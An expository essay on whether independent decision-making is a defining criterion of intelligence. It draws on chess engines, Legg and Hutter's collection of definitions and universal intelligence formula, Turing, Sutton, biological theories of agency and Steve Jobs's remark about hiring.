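# Whether independent decision-making is a defining criterion of intelligence

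## What the question asks

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, but researchers have never agreed on a definition. They disagree, among other things, about whether something must make its own decisions to count as intelligent. On one view, a person, animal or machine that only follows others' directions is not intelligent, however well it performs. On the opposing view, intelligence is an ability, and a system can have it fully even if someone else decides when and for what purpose to use it.

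Suppose an expert answers every question superbly but never does anything unless someone asks. She can name the disease shown in a set of scans, or pick which of two bridge designs will fail and explain why. But if she notices a dangerous error in a file on the next desk, she does nothing about it until someone asks about the file. Some people find it obvious that she is highly intelligent, because nobody without intelligence could give those answers. Others think that something central is missing, and that she is closer to a very good reference book.

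Whether she counts as intelligent may depend on why she sits. Her employer may have forbidden her to do anything else, she may not care what happens to the file, or she may be unable to form a plan until someone asks her a question. The description fits all three cases, so people who disagree about her may be imagining different ones.

She would do well on the most famous test of machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions two hidden players and tries to tell from their answers which is which. In the best-known version, one player is a machine. The players only have to answer questions. But according to *The New Machine*, a commentary on a report Turing wrote in 1948, the dilemma between a perfectly disciplined machine and one with some initiative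 was central to his thinking.

### Four senses of independence

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "independent", which has at least four meanings here:

- *Unsupervised execution* is carrying a task through without anyone stepping in.
- *Choice of means* is deciding how to reach a goal that someone else has set.
- *Choice of goals* is deciding what to aim at.
- *Final authority* is having no one entitled to overrule one's decisions.

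A chess program has some of these and lacks others. The engine, which works out the moves, usually runs separately from the part that draws the board, and the two exchange text commands under a standard called the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). The standard's published text, ShredderChess' *The UCI protocol as publicised by Stefan-Meyer Kahlen*, forbids an engine to start calculating before it receives the command "go". The engine then works alone and may examine millions of positions before it answers. No person could supervise that search step by step, so the engine has unsupervised execution within a single move.

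It also has choice of means, since it picks the move it will use to try to win. A user can narrow that choice. python-chess' *UCI engine communication*, the manual for a programming library that controls such engines, describes a setting that restricts the search to a list of moves. The engine still has a choice unless the list contains only one move.

A chess engine plays better than any human being without choosing its goals or having final authority over its moves. The rules of chess and the engine's programmers make checkmate the goal, and the engine never decides to lose instead. The standard requires an engine to keep accepting commands while it calculates, so a user can stop the search at any moment. The user can also read the recommended move and play a different one.

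How much the engine does unsupervised depends partly on the software around it. A player who sends "go" once an evening to check a single position is using the engine as an adviser. With a short script that sends "go" after every opposing move, the same engine can play a thousand games overnight unsupervised. The engine is identical in both uses and plays no better in the second.

People show other combinations. A monarch who leaves every task to ministers has final authority but almost no unsupervised execution. A teenager who resolves to become a drummer has chosen a goal, but his parents can still overrule him. The expert in her chair works out her answers alone and decides how to reach them, so she has unsupervised execution and choice of means. She "makes no decisions of her own" only in the sense that she does not choose what to work on.

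Acting without a prompt, which she never does, is usually an instance of one of the four senses of independence rather than a fifth. A burglar alarm goes off without a request at the time, but it is carrying out a standing instruction, which is unsupervised execution. A neighbour who sees smoke and decides that something should be done has set herself a goal.

Writers on AI draw these lines in different places and often use "autonomy" for whichever sense they have in mind. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses it for the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement, which is close to unsupervised execution. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves it for final authority, so a system is autonomous when no principal, meaning a person or body on whose behalf it acts, retains authority over it. The origin of its goals is irrelevant. A machine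 whose builder gave it all its goals and then gave up every right to control it is autonomous from its first step. On this account, operating without help is a behaviour, and a system can do it whether or not a principal retains authority over it. The same system could therefore be autonomous under one paper's definition and not the other's, without any disagreement about the facts.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, use "autonomy" in a different sense. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes them as saying that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. This definition concerns where the system's competence comes from and leaves open who directs its use. One chess engine may follow rules of thumb that grandmasters wrote down for it, while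 another has learned everything beyond the rules of the game by playing against itself. The second has far more autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, even though both play only when someone tells them to.

### Agents, agency and language models

In AI research, an *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions that affect them. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include both a human and a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off.

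*Agency* is the capacity to act towards goals, and it comes in degrees and kinds. Philosophers have usually required more for agency than engineers do. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports a standard philosophical definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally. According to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), many philosophers take this to involve beliefs and desires that explain the action, and an ability to act for reasons. AI systems are not known to have such mental states, and the paper cites this as grounds for doubting that they are genuine agents. Anyone who claims that intelligence requires agency should therefore specify which kind. The requirement is easy to meet if the engineers' kind is enough, but requiring the philosophers' kind may rule out every existing machine for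 a reason that has little to do with whether it makes decisions independently.

Agency also differs from operating alone. A system's agency depends partly on whether it can change its environment through tools, while its autonomy, in the sense used in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, depends partly on whether it stops to ask for approval. The paper gives the example of a system that runs continuously in the background of an application and processes large volumes of calculations without supervision. Such a system can have high autonomy with little agency.

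A *large language model* is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. They usually train it further to answer requests and to use tools such as a web browser. By itself, such a model resembles the expert in her chair, because it responds to text and then does nothing until more text arrives. Engineers can place the model inside a *harness*, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model can then work for hours on one instruction, searching, writing files and checking results. The harness does for the model roughly what the overnight script does for the chess engine, but its memory and tools also add to what the combined system can achieve.

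Researchers who define AI agents commonly list ability and independence as separate properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by the complexity of the goals they can handle and by their generality, meaning how well they operate across different roles and tasks. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which studies whom people regard as the cause of harm involving an AI system, relies on separating ability from independence. Its scenarios vary the system's autonomy but hold its efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. So one can at least describe a system that becomes more independent without becoming more able, but whether the two can vary freely in real systems is an empirical question.

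The same study treats autonomy as a matter of degree along several dimensions. If that is right, anyone who uses independent decision-making as a criterion has to specify how much independence is enough. Requiring some choice of means admits the chess engine, while requiring complete final authority excludes nearly every employee.

### Necessary, sufficient, or a sign

People who connect independence with intelligence need to say which kind of independence they mean and how strong the connection is. Three claims about the connection are easily confused. Here *I* stands for "is intelligent" and *D* for "decides independently", in whichever of the four senses is at issue.

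Independent decision-making is *necessary* for intelligence if everything intelligent decides independently. A single intelligent thing that does not would refute this claim, which is why the example of the expert in her chair matters so much. A *defining criterion* of intelligence is a necessary condition that holds because of what the word "intelligence" means.

If independence is *sufficient* for intelligence, then anything that decides independently is intelligent. The thermostat, unlike the expert, is a counterexample if independence means unsupervised execution, because it runs for years without intervention and few people would call it intelligent. The claim is harder to refute if independence means choosing one's own goals, because it is harder to find something that plainly does so and is plainly stupid about everything.

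The claim that independence is a *sign* of intelligence is weaker than either. It means that independent things are more likely to be intelligent than things chosen at random, or P(*I* | *D*) > P(*I*). A single counterexample does not refute it. Yellow colour is a sign of gold even though pyrite is also yellow. The criterion for gold is an atomic nucleus with 79 protons. A buyer who treats the colour as the criterion will accept pyrite and reject a gold bar that has been painted another colour.

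The distinction matters because people often use evidence for one claim to support another. Suppose that in most offices the people who make the most decisions are also the most intelligent. That would support the claim that independence is a sign of intelligence, but it would leave open whether an intelligent person who makes no decisions is less intelligent for that reason.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) denies that agency is sufficient for intelligence. Agency lets a system intervene in the world, and intelligence manages the quality of the intervention. The paper requires three further capacities for intelligence, which are learning, self-monitoring and adaptation. Learning means increasing MI(*S*, *A*; *S′*), the mutual information between the present state and action, taken together, and the state that follows. This quantity measures how much better one can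 predict what will happen next by knowing the situation and what the system did in it. Self-monitoring means tracking and regulating, over time, a ratio that has this quantity as its numerator. Adaptation means changing the range of things that the system can represent, do and reliably bring about. By this standard, current AI typically has agency and learning but lacks explicit self-monitoring and adaptation, because designers fix those ranges and outside evaluators have to notice when performance declines.

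The paper's theory denies that agency is enough for intelligence, but it still makes a kind of independence necessary. A system that cannot reshape its own repertoire, and relies on its designers to do so, is not intelligent by the paper's definition. This independence is closer to Russell and Norvig's requirement that a system draw on more than its designer put into it. It does not require the system to choose its goals or have final authority.

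Intelligence tests for people measure performance on tasks the examiner sets, which is where the silent expert excels. In the 1980s, Snyderman and Rothman surveyed psychologists and educational specialists for *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*. The respondents thought the tests adequately measured most important elements of intelligence, though they also thought the tests were somewhat biased by race and social class. If those experts were right, people can show most of what the experts meant by intelligence while doing as they are told. That counts in favour of the view that intelligence is an ability, but it falls well short of proof, because nearly everyone who takes such a test also makes their own decisions outside the examination room. A test can rank its takers correctly while leaving out something they all have, and the omission would matter only if a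 taker might lack it.

### What existing definitions contain

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) has 71 numbered entries: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. As far as Legg and Hutter knew, it was the largest and best-referenced collection at the time. If independence were a recognised part of the concept of intelligence, one would expect many of these definitions to mention it.

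Independent decision-making hardly appears in the definitions. None of the 18 collective definitions contains a word for independence, autonomy or initiative. They cover learning, reasoning, understanding and adapting to new situations. Two entries across the other two groups explicitly mention something similar, but neither clearly states the criterion.

Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who devised the first practical intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, held that intelligence rests on one fundamental faculty, "judgement, otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative", and he added the ability to adapt oneself to circumstances. He treats initiative as another name for judgement. He may have meant that a person of good judgement sees what needs doing and does it. He may equally have meant only that such a person can cope when no rule covers the case, which involves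 choosing means. His test gives little support to the first reading, since an examiner gave the child one short task after another.

The other comes from Peter Voss, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as the essential skills for acquiring knowledge in any field, "the ability to learn anything". He writes that a machine with this ability must be able to "autonomously acquire an extremely wide range of specific knowledge and skills" and improve itself through self-directed learning. Here, "autonomously" describes how the machine learns. A machine could learn chemistry without help, as Voss requires, and still use that knowledge only when someone asks it a question.

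The 71 entries mention goals much more often than independence. Fifteen refer to a goal, an end, an objective or purposeful action, ten of them from AI researchers and five from psychologists. David Wechsler, whose name is on the most widely used adult intelligence tests, included the ability "to act purposefully". The psychologist J. P. Das wrote of planning and structuring one's behaviour "with an end in view", and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel of achieving complex goals in complex environments. None of the three says who sets the goal. James Albus, an engineer, comes closer to doing so when he refers to "the system's ultimate goal", but a chess engine has an ultimate goal in that sense, and its programmers chose it. David Poole and his co-authors require an intelligent agent to be flexible to changing goals, but that flexibility is useful whether the agent sets its own goals or someone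 else does.

Two entries lean further towards independence without using the word. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines what he calls successful intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". The aims are the person's own, but Sternberg does not say that intelligence includes choosing them, or choosing them well. The AI researcher Hideyuki Nakashima describes intelligence as processing information properly in a complex environment, and insists that nobody sets the criteria for what is proper in advance; the system acquires them as it goes. Read strictly, this excludes the chess engine, which has its standard of success from the start. Nakashima's entry is perhaps the most demanding in the collection on this point.

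Cyril Burt, a British educational psychologist, by contrast separated intelligence from motivation. He called it a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and said that psychologists who measure it try to exclude whatever a child owes to "zeal, interest, industry, and the like". On his view, a child who solves a problem only when a teacher insists is no less intelligent than one who stays up at night over it, and an expert who sits idle because she does not care shows something about her character. But Burt did not exclude judgement from intelligence, and he expected a lack of intelligence to show to some degree in almost everything a child attempts. His definition therefore makes a stronger case for the intelligence of an expert who is unwilling to act than for that of one who cannot decide anything for herself.

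Writers can also read autonomy into a definition of intelligence that does not mention it. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI, defined intelligence as the quality that enables an entity "to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adopts this definition and explains that functioning appropriately generally refers to systems that behave autonomously, meaning that they perceive, make decisions and act to achieve specific goals. Nilsson's definition allows this reading but does not require it, since some entities in some environments function appropriately by waiting for instructions.

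The tally shows how people who define intelligence have used the word, but even as evidence of usage it is ambiguous. An author may leave out independence because he thinks it irrelevant, or because he takes it for granted, since the children and animals he has in mind all move about and want things. Turing had already warned against settling such questions by usage. He argued that if ordinary use fixed the meanings of "machine" and "think", we could find out whether machines think by taking a Gallup poll, which he called absurd.

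Legg and Hutter also find it hard to argue that any one definition in their collection is objectively correct. They think some are more concise, precise and general than others, and they prefer their own, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Counting how many definitions mention a feature doesn't show which definitions are precise or general, or which pass the tests of usefulness that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed. Someone who wants to add independence to the concept of intelligence can accept that few of the 71 entries mention it and still argue that most of their authors missed something.

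## The view that choosing actions is part of intelligence

The psychologists in that collection may have left independence out because every intelligent thing they knew of also acted. People who hold that choosing actions is part of intelligence argue from the definitions AI researchers use, from how learning happens, and from biology. Their arguments give good support to the claim that an intelligent thing must choose its means, much less to the claim that it must choose its goals, and almost none to the claim that it must have final authority.

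### Definitions built on goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007). The words "computational part" appear to exclude the money, strength or permission that people also need to achieve their goals. The remaining part is working out what to do, which a general in an enemy prison can still do even though he cannot win a battle. Supporters of the view can therefore say that McCarthy defined intelligence as choosing actions well.

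McCarthy did not require an intelligent thing to supply its own goal, though. He described planning programs as starting with general facts about the world, facts about the situation and a stated goal, then generating a strategy for achieving that goal. He also held that a machine should certainly count as intelligent if it passes Turing's test, which only requires it to answer questions. One of his examples, MYCIN, closely resembles the expert in her chair. This 1974 program diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments, and within its limits it did better than medical students. McCarthy criticized it for having no concept of a patient, a doctor, a hospital or death, but not for waiting for someone to bring it a case.

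He also did not think that "Is this machine intelligent or not?" has a yes-or-no answer. He wrote that intelligence involves many mechanisms and that a program with some of them is "somewhat intelligent". If so, it is hard to see how any single feature could be a defining criterion.

Richard Sutton draws a stronger conclusion from McCarthy's definition. He helped to found *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions, and won the 2024 Turing Award for that work. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) complained that the field had neglected its essential objective of letting AI systems make their own decisions and organise themselves. He was criticising programs that work well mainly because of their designers' insight into a particular problem. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he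 went further and called having a goal "the essence of intelligence". He said that a thing without goals is just a behaving system.

Sutton argues that to know something, a learner needs a way of finding out that it was wrong. A prediction can be checked against what happens, but an action can be judged only if the actor has a goal, since otherwise no action is better than any other. A cook who tastes the soup can discover that the extra salt was a mistake, because she wants the soup to taste good. Sutton objects that large language models learn what a person would write next, and that in ordinary use they then get no feedback on whether what they wrote was the right thing to say.

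As a first counterexample, Patel suggested that predicting the next piece of text is itself a goal. Sutton answered that prediction doesn't change anything in the world, because the text arrives whatever the model predicts. Patel's second counterexample was that models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seem to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that doing mathematics means computing consequences, whereas a learner has to discover how the physical world behaves. But he accepted that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof and are "in some way given that goal".

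I think that last remark settles what Sutton's criterion requires.

A system could meet the criterion even if all its goals came from other people. Many language models would then meet it, since developers now routinely train them further by rewarding correct solutions and finished tasks.

Sutton's 2025 wording makes goals a defining criterion of intelligence, but he has since put the point more mildly. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital conversation about the company the two men founded, he called having a goal a "central part of intelligence" and estimated that the skilled use of language makes up 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence. If a system can have a quarter of intelligence, then one without a goal is incomplete rather than entirely unintelligent.

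It also matters what counts as having a goal. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a summary of a note Sutton published in 2016, Sutton borrowed an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if an observer can understand it better by its outcomes than by its mechanism, so whether a thermostat has a goal may depend on whether the observer is a householder or a repairer. A chess engine easily meets this definition, because its opponent will predict its moves far better by assuming that it is trying to win than by reading its code.

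### A formula for intelligence

Much AI research is now organized around agents. The 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, as quoted in a list of definitions kept at the University at Buffalo, defines AI as the study of agents. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses this definition as a formula.

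In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads a toss of two coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best plan is always to guess one. But if each coin lands heads more than two times in three, two heads becomes the most likely result, and a player who keeps count will change her guess.

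An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. Legg and Hutter score a policy as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the policy. Given the whole history of observations, rewards and actions, it assigns a probability to each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment. Given the same history, it assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward.
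- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A long random string has high complexity.
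- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent that expects the world to be simple will do well in the environments that are weighted most heavily.

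Suppose that there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 2 bits. Their weights would be 1/2 and 1/4.

| | Reward in the first environment (weight 1/2) | Reward in the second environment (weight 1/4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 |

Policy B is rated more intelligent, although it does worse in the environment with the greater weight, because A does very poorly in the other one. Different weights can reverse the order. If the second environment took 3 bits to describe, its weight would be 1/8, and A would score higher, 0.475 to 0.45. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, and no program can compute K exactly, so one can only approximate the score.

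The formula requires the selection of actions, because what it scores is a policy. If a ventriloquist supplies every word that seems to come from a dummy, the policy and the score belong to the ventriloquist. The view is right to that extent, since something that has each of its moves chosen for it shows no intelligence of its own. But the requirement is very weak, because a policy need not involve deliberation. Legg and Hutter allow even a program that only prints the digits of a square root to count as an agent, though presumably one with very little intelligence.

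Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out who chooses the goal. The environment supplies the reward, and the agent doesn't choose what earns it. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but that would have limited the agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would have excluded agents without language. They settled on rewards, as animal trainers do. A dog may always want the treat, but the trainer decides whether the dog earns it by sitting or by solving a puzzle. The formula also leaves out who has final authority over the agent's actions, because it counts a supervisor who can cancel them as part of the environment.

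The expert in her chair also has a policy, which is to answer when asked and otherwise do nothing. It earns a lot of reward in settings that reward good answers, and little in settings that reward unprompted action. A colleague who answered equally well and also raised the alarm about the file would therefore outscore her. This supports the view, but her silence only lowers her score and doesn't disqualify her. If her employer punishes unprompted action, silence is the best policy there and doesn't lower her score. The formula also doesn't distinguish an expert who could act but does not care to from one who cannot form a plan, because both receive the same reward. Burt, who wanted to keep zeal out of the measurement of intelligence, would have counted that as a defect.

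Breadth affects the score most. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low score because it does well in only one environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed its past actions, repeats the best one nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. Neither machine chooses its own goals. The crude learner scores higher because it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment, whereas a change in the rules of chess would leave Deep Blue useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

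Legg and Hutter include goals for a practical reason. They allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective, or might have no desire to use its intelligence on its surroundings. They write that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. That is a good reason to measure intelligence through action, but it does not show that intelligence consists of action. Doctors measure lung capacity by having patients blow into a tube, but patients still have that capacity when they aren't blowing.

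### Discipline and initiative

A defender of the view can answer that the comparison with lungs fails because reasoning involves choices before any outward act. Turing provides the best support for this answer. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote that discipline is not enough to produce intelligence. A machine has discipline, in his sense, when it reliably carries out whatever instructions it receives. He called whatever else intelligence needs "initiative" and did not define it further.

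Turing's typical example of a problem that calls for initiative was to find a number with a stated property. Whoever poses the problem sets the goal, and the initiative lies in the search, so Turing's requirement seems narrower than independent decision-making in general. In 1950 he gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or try numbers at random, until one reaches 81. Turing used the example to argue for putting a random element into learning machines, because a systematic search may have to get through a huge block of cases that contains no solution.

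The same is true of proofs. At most points in a proof, the rules of logic permit many next steps, all of them sound. Turing wrote that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". The expert makes similar choices whenever she reads a scan, and she couldn't reach an answer without them. This is the best argument for making choice of means a defining criterion of intelligence, and the expert meets that criterion just by reading scans.

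Turing also addressed an objection Ada Lovelace had raised a century earlier. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. If that is true of all machines, one might conclude that any intelligence in their output belongs to the people who gave the orders.

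Turing replied that the Analytical Engine was in principle a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that thinks for itself, if such a machine is possible. To the complaint that machines never do anything new, he answered that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He also said that machines often surprised him. He thought people deny that machines can surprise us because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

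The reply about surprise is the weakest of these, since dice surprise people too, and Turing did not expect it to persuade his critic. His remarks on learning are more persuasive. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, so, Turing wrote, it seems strange to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

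Turing's machine would still learn to follow orders. Once it had accepted that what the teacher says is true, a command such as "Do your homework now" could lead it to start its homework. Turing thought intelligent behaviour was presumably a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation, "but a rather slight one", since a large departure would produce random behaviour or pointless loops.

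Turing compared minds that are inactive between questions to a small atomic pile, in which the disturbance caused by a neutron from outside dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. If he was right, a definition of intelligence that required self-sustaining thought would exclude most people.

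### Learning by acting

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, give agency a larger role than Turing did. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, and they regard agency as central to how both natural and artificial systems become intelligent. They break it down into seven capacities, each of which a system may have to a greater or lesser degree:

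1. *Representation*: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. *Goal-directedness*: having or acquiring goals, and directing resources such as energy or thought towards them.
3. *Expectation*: using the first two to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. *Decision-making*: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other standard.
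5. *Planning and self-monitoring*: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. *Learning*: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. *Autonomy*: exercising the other six more or less without outside control or intervention.

On this view, a sponge larva has a little intelligence. It has no real nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a low level of intelligence. Decision-making is assessed separately from autonomy, so a system might decide well even if somebody intervened often.

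Chai and Railton group these capacities because together they let a system coordinate its work on a task, such as pursuing a goal while circumstances change. They link agency to learning by arguing that every action is also an experiment. An agent acts on an expectation, and if the result contradicts it, the agent can correct its picture of the world. Action can also reveal things that watching does not. For example, a person who watches a barometer will find that it falls before storms, but she can find out that it does not cause them by pushing the needle down herself.

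Sutton uses the human body as an example. Adults can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell her how to move her tongue to say it. Javed adds in Sequoia Capital's conversation that copying someone else's muscle movements exactly would produce a different sound, because no two mouths are alike. The child has to try sounds and listen to the results. Even if she says only what adults tell her to say, she is therefore constantly choosing how to make the sounds.

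Patel objected that people learn a great deal by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for any individual to reason out, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account but considered such learning a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. Patel had argued earlier in the conversation that anyone trying to replicate intelligence should want to know what sets people apart, since no other animal can go to the moon. Astronomy is another difficulty for the argument, because astronomers worked out the motions of the planets without moving any of them. They could find out that a prediction was wrong just by watching.

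Some evidence for this view comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules and no human games. After each game, it adjusted its estimates of which positions and moves lead to a win. According to Chai and Railton, its developers concluded that its play improved as they removed human input, and it found entirely new moves. Kasparov wrote that the program had become the expert on the underlying structure of chess. Sutton said the result made him feel vindicated.

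AlphaZero chose every move in its training games, but people supplied the rules, defined winning as success, and decided when training would start and stop. The program was independent in Russell and Norvig's sense because it learned from its own experience, without human opinions about how to play, but it didn't choose its goals. AlphaZero's success also doesn't show that choosing moves was what helped, since self-play provided an enormous number of games at exactly the program's own level, each with an accurate result.

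How a thing acquires intelligence is also distinct from what intelligence is. If engineers copy the trained AlphaZero onto a second computer, the copy plays as well as the original without ever having played a training game. Sutton expects people to copy intelligent robots that have already learned instead of teaching each one from scratch. A copied robot would immediately be as capable as the one that had spent years learning. So even if all intelligence began in action, that past action would be part of its history, not part of what intelligence is.

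Sutton would add that the copies should keep learning, which is the stronger part of the argument. A copy of AlphaZero that can no longer learn still plays brilliant chess, but like Deep Blue, it can't adapt if the rules change. Chai and Railton similarly claim that we can say a system solves problems itself, rather than through luck or outside manipulation, partly because it keeps adjusting to feedback from its actions. If intelligence includes the ability to learn from new experience, an intelligent system may need to be able to try things and observe the results, though it can do this on tasks set by others. Whether a system could become highly capable without acting at all is an empirical question.

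Chai and Railton offer one argument that covers choosing goals as well as actions. They note that people operating today's AI systems set most of the systems' goals, whereas animals and people also form and revise their final aims. They suggest that this is useful because fixed responses make an agent less able to adapt to new circumstances or explore. But someone else can change an agent's goals. A driverless taxi gets a new destination from each passenger and has to find a new route every time, which takes as much flexibility as if it had picked the destinations itself.

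### Goals of one's own

Some theorists of biology would say that the taxi's passengers have goals but the taxi does not. On this view, only a living thing, or something that maintains itself as living things do, can have goals of its own.

The argument begins with what makes something good or bad for a system. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and without food it will stop working and fall apart, so sugar is good for it whatever anybody else thinks. A chess engine runs just as well after a defeat as after a victory, so losing is bad only for the people who wanted it to win. If solving a problem means fixing something that is bad for oneself, then the engine, unlike the bacterium, has no problems to solve. The engine's apparent intelligence would then be a tool that people use to solve their own problems.

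Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde developed the idea in *Defining Agency* (2009). They require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, to be a source of its interactions with them, and to regulate those interactions by standards that come from its own need to keep going. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues in *Free Agents* (2023) that living things evolved to have their own reasons for acting, starting with the need to stay alive. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues connect the argument to thinking in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). They argue that before anyone can apply a rule, something has to pick out what matters from an indefinitely large number of facts. In their view, organisms can do this because they continually build and maintain themselves, and no algorithm can do it.

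This is the only one of the arguments that makes the origin of goals essential, and if it succeeds, it excludes every existing AI system. But its reason for excluding them has little to do with decision-making. A robot that chose all its aims, took orders from nobody and ran a large company well for fifty years would still not count as intelligent if it did not maintain itself in the required way. A soldier who had only ever acted on orders would meet the requirement because he eats, breathes and heals. The argument therefore doesn't support the view that the soldier is unintelligent because he only obeys.

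The argument also confuses goals that are one's own with goals that one has chosen. Natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to seek sugar, much as programmers gave the chess engine its tendency to seek checkmate. Neither chose its goal, though only the bacterium has a stake in the result.

Solving a problem also doesn't require having it. A doctor who cures a patient's pneumonia solves the patient's problem, and she would deserve no more credit for intelligence if the pneumonia were her own. Defenders of the biological view can answer that she understands what illness means only because she is a living thing that can fall ill. That may be so, but it is a claim about where understanding comes from, and it would need evidence that nothing could acquire the same understanding in another way. Jaeger and colleagues come closest to giving an argument for it. Their case depends on whether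 an algorithm could ever sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones in an open-ended world, which people can partly test by giving machines tasks without telling them what matters.

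## The argument from hiring capable people

Another argument for the view starts in the workplace and needs no theory of life or learning. A firm that recruits a brilliant engineer and then dictates every line of her work seems to have wasted her salary. It is tempting to conclude that making decisions was the point of hiring her, and that making decisions is therefore what her intelligence amounts to. In steps, the argument goes:

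1. We hire capable people for their intelligence.
2. What we want from them is decisions that we did not spell out.
3. So deciding independently is what intelligence consists in.
4. So a system that needs someone to tell it what to do lacks intelligence.

Both premises about hiring are roughly true of many jobs, but not of as many as the argument needs. They also do not establish the claim about what intelligence consists of. The claim about systems that must be told what to do depends on whether "what to do" means the goal or every step towards it.

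### What Steve Jobs said

The popular source of the argument is a remark by Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, in an interview with Terry Gross broadcast on the radio programme Fresh Air on February 22, 1996. According to excerpts in WKNO's *Steve Jobs* (2011), he said that Apple hired "truly great people" and gave them room to do great work, whereas a lot of companies hired people and told them what to do. "We hire people to tell us what to do," he said, explaining that Apple was paying them a lot of money and "their job is to figure out what to do and tell us".

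WIST (2017), a collection of quotations, records a common variant of the remark, in which it "doesn't make sense to hire smart people" and then tell them what to do. In the 1996 passage, Jobs spoke of great people rather than smart ones, and people may be great because of their taste, persistence or experience as much as their intelligence. The premise that employers hire for intelligence therefore comes partly from the rewording.

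Jobs's actual remark also doesn't describe independent decision-making. People who work out what to do and then tell their employer are giving advice, which the employer can reject. Great ideas could come from anywhere at Apple, but Jobs kept final authority. In the same interview, he recalled a fight there over introducing the mouse, when many colleagues thought a graphical interface was crazy. He said he won because he was the chairman and the largest stockholder.

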